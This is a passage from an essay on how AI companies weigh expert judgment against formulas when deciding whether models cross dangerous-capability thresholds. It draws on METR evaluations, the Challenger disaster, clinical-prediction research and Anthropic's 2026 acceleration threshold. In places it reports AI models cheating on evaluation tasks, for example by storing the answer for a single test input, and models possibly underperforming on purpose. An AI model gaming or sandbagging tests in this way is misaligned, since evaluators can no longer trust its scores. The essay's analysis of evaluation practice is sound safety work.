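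Cowan and colleagues seem right about the wire, which takes one sentence to describe now that people know it matters. They are less convincing about the grease, and least convincing about the baker's judgment of what is acceptable. Their argument should apply better to AI evaluation than to lasers, because an evaluator's prompts, code and logs are already in writing. But instructions for evaluating a model go out of date quickly. A team could spend two months documenting how to get the best performance from a model and finish just as its successor came out.

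### The craft of evaluating a model

METR explains how it runs one kind of test in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

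Before the main test, METR's staff choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. They try it on a small set of practice tasks and fix "spurious failures". Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. They check whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and whether it cheated. The runs could in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

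Much of what staff need to know when they choose prompts and tools is relational, meaning that it could be written down but hasn't been. For example, a model might keep failing because a tool returns results in the wrong format for it. Someone who had seen this before could fix it in minutes and add a note for the next person. It's harder to know when to stop looking for such problems. A model that still fails a task after three days of adjustments may be incapable of it, or may need more adjustments.

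The Glasgow physicists faced the same ambiguity. In their experiment, almost every mistake lowered the reading, so a surprisingly high value was more believable than a low one. Poor preparation also tends to make an AI model look weaker than it is, but evaluators can't trust high scores in the same way, because the model may have cheated or seen the answers in training.

Reading transcripts requires very little somatic knowledge, meaning skill held in the body. The nearest equivalent is the practised eye of someone who has read hundreds of them and may stop at an odd line without knowing why. Machines already do some of this work. METR uses language models and keyword searches as well as people to find suspicious runs. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably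 wasn't underperforming on purpose. Somatic knowledge matters more in the dangerous activity being tested for, where a novice would need the manual skill to keep cells alive.

Recognizing a wrong result depends more on collective knowledge. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to make a program faster, and the model notices that the test uses only one input, so it stores the answer for that input. Most programmers would call that cheating, but they might call it good engineering if the model stored answers for inputs that users often enter. METR can write guidance about this, but someone still has to apply it to tricks that nobody foresaw when writing it. METR has several people review the flagged runs before it changes any scores.

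Evaluators also have to interpret refusals. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in capability tests as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. That choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. Another evaluator could count the same refusals as failures and report that the model is less capable. Martino Lena objects that OpenAI disclosed the choice without distinguishing it from a technical detail.

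### How much the choices change the score

METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it automatically. A program might check only whether code passes its tests, while an experienced engineer would also ask whether anyone could maintain it. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, so that neither the model nor the human needs the background that comes with a real job. That makes the comparison between them fair, but it leaves out much of the tacit knowledge that Collins studied.

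METR's time horizons also depend on how long people took to complete the tasks. METR usually sets a task's length by averaging the times of the people who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler (2026) also took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If the human times were too long or too short across the board by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model that METR credits with ten hours could then have a horizon of a little over four hours, or of 23.

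In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In the new estimates, difficulty for AI rose much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

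The trend is more stable than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler's estimate of how fast horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that remeasuring the more recent models with new tasks and infrastructure left the long-run doubling time at 196 days. This stability helps forecasters, but a company deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold has to rely on that model's score.

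Designing a good test is also hard to delegate. METR asked AI models to invent new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the efforts of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. AI models may learn to design good tests before anyone writes down how to do it.

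Experts can also be unsure what to make of evidence they have all seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential material, much of which had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it showed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Like the laser builders, it had a competitive reason to withhold some relational knowledge. The published version gives METR's conclusions but not enough information for readers to repeat the assessment.

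After the sapphire study, Collins suggested that scientists report how hard a measurement had been, including how many attempts it took before their first success and how many they still need now. AI developers could similarly publish how many weeks they spent preparing a model for a test, how many set-ups they tried and how much the last few changes improved the score. If the score was still rising when they stopped, readers would know to treat it as a minimum. METR already asks developers for something similar. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The checklist couldn't replace the testers' skill, but it let METR ask about things it couldn't learn from the scores alone.

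### The Challenger launch

A procedure can also fail when an expert notices a danger but can't express it in the form the procedure requires. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of each booster. Unusually cold weather was forecast, and cold rubber closes gaps more slowly. They recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight.

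NASA's managers challenged the recommendation in a teleconference that evening. On the 53°F flight, more soot had blown past the seals than on any other, but some had also got past them on a flight at 75°F, so the figures showed no clear effect of temperature. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, argued that the soot from the cold flight was much blacker, which suggested a more serious leak. When the managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff. The seals failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

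A presidential commission on the Challenger disaster described pressure to keep to the launch schedule, broken rules and managers who hadn't told their superiors about the engineers' objections. Many people concluded that NASA had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought so too, and began studying the case as an example of organizational misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she changed her mind. She checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's own requirements and found that the managers had followed the rules each time.

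Vaughan started again and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included a National Archives collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) calls the pattern she found the normalization of deviance. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the seals. When it did, engineers investigated, tried a fix or found a reason to think the damage was tolerable, and NASA formally accepted the risk. The shuttle came back safely. The next time the seals were damaged, the engineers were less surprised and could compare the damage with what NASA had already accepted. No single decision looked reckless to the people making it, but over several years they came to treat as normal a problem that would have alarmed them at the start.

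Vaughan concluded that the Challenger disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct", though she didn't deny that NASA was under pressure to launch. If the managers were already following the rules, stricter obedience wouldn't have saved the crew. NASA's reviews had repeatedly accepted damaged seals, and the engineers couldn't reverse that judgment without data.

The demand for data made sense, because engineers on a project as complicated as the shuttle always have worries, and it would never have flown if any one of them could stop a launch. But the data were missing partly because nobody had flown a shuttle in such cold weather before. Boisjoly later told the commission that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, instead of NASA having to show that it was safe. Under the usual burden of proof, his inability to give a number would have been a reason to wait. Waiting for warmer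 weather would also have done far less harm than losing a shuttle.

Procedures at AI companies could go wrong in a similar way. At OpenAI, a red-teamer's serious but unquantifiable worry might end up on the secondary list of research topics. Google DeepMind's analysts might have a sensible reason each time they moved an alert threshold, but many such moves could repeat what happened with the O-rings. An AI company might also have less warning than NASA, whose engineers could recover the boosters and inspect the seals after each flight. The company may never find out that someone has misused its model.

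Boisjoly was right, but people remember his warning because Challenger broke apart the next morning. We rarely hear about engineers who feared a disaster that didn't happen, so this one case can't show how much a company should trust an expert who has a strong feeling but no numbers.

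## Whether formulas weigh evidence better than experts

Testing whether experts are generally more reliable than formulas requires many cases with known outcomes, not just one like Roger Boisjoly's warning before the *Challenger* launch. Psychologists have compared the two on such cases since at least the 1940s, mostly with predictions about people, such as which students will get good grades or which prisoners will commit another crime.

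In 1943, Theodore Sarbin published an early comparison of how well college counselors and a statistical formula predicted students' grades. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gives the results as correlations, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. For one group of 73 students, the formula's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 and the counselors' at 0.35. For another group of 89, the correlations were 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counselors.

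Sarbin's formula is an example of mechanical combination, while the counselors used holistic judgment. The two methods differ only in how they combine evidence. A formula can still rely on experts, since its inputs can include an interviewer's rating or a doctor's reading of an X-ray.

### The record since 1954

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. Many of his colleagues disliked this conclusion, and researchers have been rechecking it ever since.

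Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set out two conditions for a fair comparison in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The expert and the formula should have the same data, and researchers should test the formula on new cases, not the ones they used to build it. One of their examples was a study by Lewis Goldberg, who asked 29 clinicians and trainees to decide from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg's rule was to add the scores on three of the test's scales, subtract the scores on two others, and call the patient psychotic if the result was 45 or more. The rule was right 70% of the time, while the judges averaged 62% and the best judge reached 67%.

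*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in 6 to 16%. The rest showed little difference. More experienced experts didn't close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews.

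Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, spanning 56 years. In the most rigorous comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage was 17% for predictions of violent or criminal behavior, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

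The gap was larger in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues combined 17 studies of employees and students, and found that formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' predictions. Squaring these correlations shows that the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8%. The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and organizations and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. For some academic outcomes there was almost no difference (0.47 and 0.46). In one study of 38 students, faculty members did much better than the formula.

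Much of this evidence is old. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews cited to show that structured assessments of offenders are better than unstructured ones. Two thirds of the underlying studies were from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. The team's own later review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), included only direct comparisons. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, the tools' total scores were still significantly more accurate.

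Recent medical evidence is less favorable to formulas. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models in predicting patient outcomes. One measure was the chance that a patient who later had the outcome had received a higher risk estimate than one who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. In 124 direct comparisons, the models did significantly better in 25%, the doctors did significantly better in 28%, and the rest showed no significant difference. Nearly all of the studies had a high risk of bias.

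The models did have better calibration in the four studies that compared it. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that surgeons were good at telling which patients were more likely to die but consistently overestimated the risk. Scoring tools generally did better than surgeons, and tools that included the surgeon's opinion did best.

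This matters for AI because a capability threshold is an absolute level. A red-teamer might correctly judge that a new model is more dangerous than the last one but misjudge whether either is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

### Why formulas do well

Psychologists often explain these results with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised and others later put into mathematical form. Suppose a loan officer reads five financial figures about each of a hundred companies and rates how likely each one is to go bankrupt. A researcher can fit one linear formula (a weighted sum of the five figures) to what happened to the companies, and another to the officer's ratings. The officer's accuracy is then

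*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

where

- *r* is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the outcomes.
- *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them, which shows how predictable bankruptcy is from these five figures.
- *Rs* is the correlation between the officer's ratings and the formula fitted to those ratings, which shows how consistently the officer weights the figures.
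- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the officer gives each figure roughly the weight it deserves.
- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above zero if the officer knows something useful that a weighted sum misses, such as a rumor about a company's biggest customer.

Suppose *Re* is 0.8, *Rs* is 0.7, *G* is 0.9 and *C* is 0. The second half of the equation is then zero, so the officer's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If the officer applied the same weights to every company, *Rs* would be 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.72. The officer would know no more about bankruptcy, and the improvement would come entirely from no longer rating similar companies differently because of fatigue, mood or the previous file.

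Replacing the officer with a formula fitted to the officer's own ratings gives perfect consistency. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. It loses whatever the officer knew that the formula leaves out, because the second half of the equation is zero when *Rs* is 1. In this example, the officer would do better than the formula only if *C* were more than about 0.50.

*C* is rarely that high. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks, covering almost 320,000 judgments. *C*, the correlation between what a formula fitted to the judge's ratings misses and what a formula fitted to the outcomes misses, averaged 0.05. The correlation between the two formulas' predictions (*G*) averaged 0.81. The judge's formula correlated with the judge's ratings at an average of 0.80 (*Rs*), and the outcome formula correlated with the outcomes at an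 average of 0.79 (*Re*). The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, while formulas fitted to their own ratings would have averaged 0.64.

These averages include many students doing artificial tasks. *C* was higher (0.17) in tasks that used experts. It was also higher when judges had to find the relevant information themselves instead of getting it from the experimenter (0.13, compared with 0.03). Both results suggest that experts notice things that researchers leave out of their formulas, as the tacit knowledge research would predict. But in the loan example, a *C* of 0.17 would raise the officer's accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.58.

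Goldberg tested bootstrapping in 1970 by fitting a formula to the judgments of each clinician who had read the personality tests. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and reported an improvement in 42. The average gain in correlation was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the confidence interval for experts included zero. Replacing weather forecasters with formulas fitted to their judgments made no difference to the accuracy of temperature or rainfall forecasts.

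The case for replacing an expert with a model of that expert is fairly weak. A formula based on actual outcomes is easier to justify because it can also correct the expert's mistaken weights.

### How much the weights matter

The simplest formula gives every piece of evidence the same weight. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells an example from Dawes, who predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. In one set of data, 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

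*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several kinds of formula with human judges. For the "random" formulas, Dawes chose the weights at random but gave each the right sign, so that better test scores, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. The numbers are correlations with the actual outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
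|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did better than the judges. Equal weights did better than fitted ones in every comparison except the first, where Goldberg had data on 861 patients. The studies of graduate students had only about a hundred cases each, and weights fitted to so few cases partly reflect coincidences in the sample.

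Equal weights do well because different pieces of evidence usually point in the same direction. If two tests' scores correlate at 0.5 and the best formula counts one test twice as much as the other, a formula that counts them equally will give scores that correlate with the best formula's at 0.98. The hard part is choosing what to measure and knowing whether a high score is good or bad.

Dawes also described a decision for which there were no past outcomes to fit a formula to. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents said the bullets would cause terrible injuries, and each side brought its own ballistics experts. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked officials and members of the public how much they cared about stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders.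 They asked ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those three qualities, which they then weighted equally. The bullet that scored best had more stopping power than the one the police were using and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

An AI company could divide its work in the same way, with virologists rating how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon and someone else deciding how much each stage should count. But Denver only had to pick the best bullet from a list. A sum of equally weighted scores can show that one model is more worrying than another, but not whether either has crossed a threshold. Someone still has to choose the cutoff, and Goldberg could choose 45 only because he knew the patients' diagnoses.

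### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. After working together for several years to find out where they disagreed, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They argued that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert has had a long time to learn those cues with prompt, clear feedback.

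Chess players meet both conditions, as do experienced nurses who notice that a premature baby is getting an infection, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions can be trusted, because people can feel just as sure without having had any chance to learn whether such intuitions are right.

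Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people how each case had turned out improved their judgment, but people did improve when someone explained how the cues related to the outcome. Most of those experiments were short, so they don't rule out learning from years of experience. They suggest that people can have trouble learning from a series of outcomes when there are many cues and the results are noisy.

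The experts who evaluate AI models meet the two conditions for some questions but not others. A security researcher who tries to exploit a browser finds out quickly whether the attack worked, and may have done this thousands of times. Their opinion of how well a model writes exploits deserves a lot of weight. The same researcher has much less experience to draw on when predicting that criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital network. Biosecurity experts have even less to go on, because so few people have ever attempted a biological attack. Experts' forecasts for the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran were far too high.

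AI companies also affect the feedback they get on their risk judgments. Suppose a red team warns that a model is dangerous, the company adds safeguards, and no attack follows. That could mean the safeguards worked or the warning was wrong, and the red team can't tell which.

### What a formula would need

A formula for catastrophic AI risk would lack three advantages that the formulas in Meehl's tradition had, so AI companies might not be able to rely on one if they can't fully trust their experts' intuition.

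Researchers who compared formulas with experts knew how their cases had turned out. Sarbin could look up the students' grades, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the safety frameworks describe, so there are no such outcomes to check predictions against. A record of no catastrophes is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If 50 similar models had been released without a disaster, the chance of disaster per release could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That record couldn't rule out a 1% risk per release, which would be alarming.

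A company could fit the formula to a substitute outcome, such as how much each model helped novices in a laboratory trial. But a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per predictor, so a formula with six test scores would require trials of about 60 models. The trial by Hong and colleagues would count as only one case, because its AI group used several companies' models at once.

The researchers' cases also came from a fairly stable population. Kuncel and colleagues answered the objection that a hiring formula goes out of date when jobs change by arguing that what makes someone good at a job has changed little over the decades. They added that a formula keeps most of its accuracy unless a predictor's weight changes from positive to negative, which they said nobody had observed.

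That could easily happen with AI models. In a hiring formula, a better test score is always a good sign or at worst an irrelevant one. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring if the model can't do the task, but it may be a bad sign if the model is underperforming on purpose. Also, once models score 100% on a benchmark, as Astra did on ExploitBench, it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

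The third advantage was that the same kind of decision was repeated many times. A bank that uses a slightly better formula for 10,000 loans will almost certainly make more money, even though the formula gets many individual loans wrong. Formulas for predicting violence also make many mistakes. Palo Alto University cites a review of 73 samples in which only 41% of the people classified as high risk went on to commit a violent offense. An AI company makes only a few major release decisions a year and can't rely on the good ones to make up for a disastrous one. Meehl thought experts should sometimes depart from a formula, as when it predicts that someone will go to the cinema but they learn that the person has just broken a leg. A new AI model may present several such surprises.

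An AI company would therefore mislead readers if it cited the 10% or 13% advantage in favor of its own scoring system, because those figures come from formulas that researchers had checked against outcomes. It also matters who did the checking. Palo Alto University describes a 2013 review in which studies by the designers of risk assessment tools reported about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did.

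### What still helps without outcomes

Some of what made formulas successful doesn't depend on knowing the outcomes, and consistency is the easiest part to copy. A company can measure its reviewers' consistency by giving them the same evidence twice, several months apart and with the model's name removed, or by giving it to two separate panels. If the answers differ, the company knows that at least one is wrong without waiting for an attack.

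But consistency won't do much for accuracy if the evidence is poor. In the lens model, a judge with a *C* of zero gains *G* · *Re* · (1 − *Rs*) by becoming perfectly consistent. The loan officer gained 0.22. If *G* were 0.3 and *Re* were 0.4, which may be closer to the situation with catastrophic risk, the same change would raise accuracy only from 0.08 to 0.12. The company would be consistently making judgments hardly better than guesses. Consistency would still make it easier to compare one model with the next, and harder for anyone to quietly apply a lower standard shortly before a launch.

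Companies can also have experts write down their ratings before they discuss them. Averaging works because one person's errors partly cancel out another's, but only if they don't all make the same errors. If *k* experts are each off by a typical amount σ, and their errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

If five experts' errors are unrelated, the error variance of their average is 0.2σ², and the typical error is 55% smaller than a single expert's. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ², and the typical error is only 18% smaller. Experts will probably make more similar errors if they hear a senior colleague's opinion first, all work for the same company, or rely on the same virology exam. Adding more such experts won't help much.

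A simple average or median is usually good enough for combining the results. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that when there are too few cases to fit a formula, several experts can set the weights together. Before testing begins, a company could have a panel decide that a laboratory study counts twice as much as an exam, and then publish that decision. Nobody could show that two is the right number, but people would notice if the company changed it after seeing the results.

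Equal or agreed weights help less when every input has the same flaw. If six written exams all omit the physical skill of keeping cells alive, their combined score will be very stable but will not measure that skill.

### Estimating AI risk with numbers

Some researchers have gone further and tried to turn benchmark scores into probabilities of harm. In an early attempt, the 2025 pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, cybersecurity specialists at a workshop looked at results from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed at one step of an attack with help from a model that could solve those challenges. Their estimates produced a distribution of probabilities for each level of performance, which the researchers proposed using for "indicative probability estimates" when future models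 take the same test. The researchers called the work preliminary and recommended more participants, longer discussions and further rounds of estimation.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends this to whole scenarios. The researchers divide a scenario into parameters, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed, and match each parameter to a benchmark. Experts estimate every parameter at five levels of model capability. They first estimate alone, then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second estimates. This procedure is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". To reduce overconfidence, each expert gives a best guess, a range, and a degree of confidence in that range.

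For a model with 20 parameters, each expert gives 100 estimates before the discussion and another 100 after it. The researchers spread the two rounds over a longer period because scenarios often have tens of parameters.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks. It breaks each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and links the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. A computer then draws values repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total harm. The report also compares people's estimates with those from language models acting as experts, which are much cheaper to collect. Language models can answer thousands of such questions, but copies of one model are likely to share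 the same errors, so averaging the answers of a hundred copies may improve accuracy very little.

The spread among experts matters more in a calculation like this than in a single forecast, because disagreements multiply. In simplified form,

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If the panel's highest estimate for each of these four quantities is three times its lowest, an expert who always gives the highest estimate will calculate 81 times as much harm as one who always gives the lowest. If the disagreements about the four quantities are unrelated, the typical spread in the total is smaller but still about ninefold. Reporting only the average would hide this spread. With a ninefold spread, one expert could put the risk well below a company's limit and another well above it, even though both had seen the same benchmark scores.

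These models are mechanical in that the same estimates always produce the same total. But the estimates are still expert opinion, and the arithmetic doesn't make them more accurate. Nuclear engineers use similar methods, but they can check many of their estimates against how often pumps and valves have failed.

The risk models are good for finding where experts disagree. Two people who differ about whether an AI model is "too dangerous" may find that they agree on how much it helps an attacker but differ widely on how many attackers there are. Better tests of the AI model wouldn't settle that, but information from the police or intelligence agencies might. If they instead disagree about how often novices succeed, someone can run a trial.

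Researchers can also get some of the missing feedback by asking experts for forecasts they can check within months, such as which Cybench tasks the next model will solve or how many participants in a trial will finish. They could then give more weight to the experts who did well, as Roger Cooke proposed for other technical risks. Someone good at predicting benchmark results may still be bad at predicting terrorism, but a company would at least know which of its advisers had been right on the questions it could check.

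## Deciding when the evidence is close to the threshold

Even when a threshold is exact, measurements can be slightly wrong, so AI companies have to decide how to treat a model whose results land close to it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each treated a model as having crossed a threshold without being sure that it had. Police usually do the opposite with a driver clocked at 71 miles an hour in a 70 zone, letting the driver go because the device might be wrong.

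Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with the stricter safeguards its policy required for models that could help people who have basic technical training obtain biological weapons. The company had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it hadn't determined that the model had the ability. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a web browser and carry out long tasks, as having "High" capability in biology, even without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

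A short calculation shows why this can be sensible. Suppose *p* is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *L* is the expected loss if it has crossed and the safeguards are missing, and *C* is the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when

*p* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If missing safeguards would be nine times as costly as unnecessary ones, the company should act once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model is over the line.

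A company that acts on such a small chance will often restrict a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, so outsiders learn little about the model from the announcement. The company also has less reason to pay for tests that would show whether the model has crossed it, since the safeguards are already in place.

Halting development, which OpenAI's framework requires at the Critical level, is far more disruptive than blocking some biology questions. A company would therefore want considerably more evidence before declaring a model Critical than before blocking those questions.

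### Doubling the pace of AI progress

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers disagreed publicly about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If each generation of models does more of the work of building the next, capabilities could improve faster than people can test them. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace its researchers or if its pace of progress doubles. The disagreement was about the pace.

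*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) divides the test into two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI doing research is causing the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic.

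Because AI progress compounds, the policy counts progress as "twice as fast" when the company fits two years of usual progress into one. If the usual gain is 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace makes it 81-fold (9 × 9). Someone who doubled the gain itself, to 18-fold, would set a much lower bar, only about 1.3 times the usual pace. In general, if the usual yearly gain is *g* and progress is *a* times as fast, the new yearly gain is *g*^*a*, and the threshold is at *a* = 2.

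### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic changed the wording of the threshold shortly before applying it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both the change and the company's assessment of where it stood relative to the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software. The company thought AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

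METR also read a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. On the policy's scale, that is a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2.

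METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are correct for 1.97, but a reader who sees only "less than two" can't tell whether the factor is 1.97 or 1.2.

Some of Anthropic's other published estimates were lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites at least 1.5 from the September system card (the document describing a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly.

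Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and in early November it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5 METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's current pace and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is a weaker claim than that they probably had.

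On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it amended its prospectus to say that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

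Testing a company's latest model does not show how fast the company is progressing. When METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff (METR, 2026). Estimating the pace of the whole company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. A system card is therefore an awkward place to announce whether this threshold has been met, although many readers would look there.

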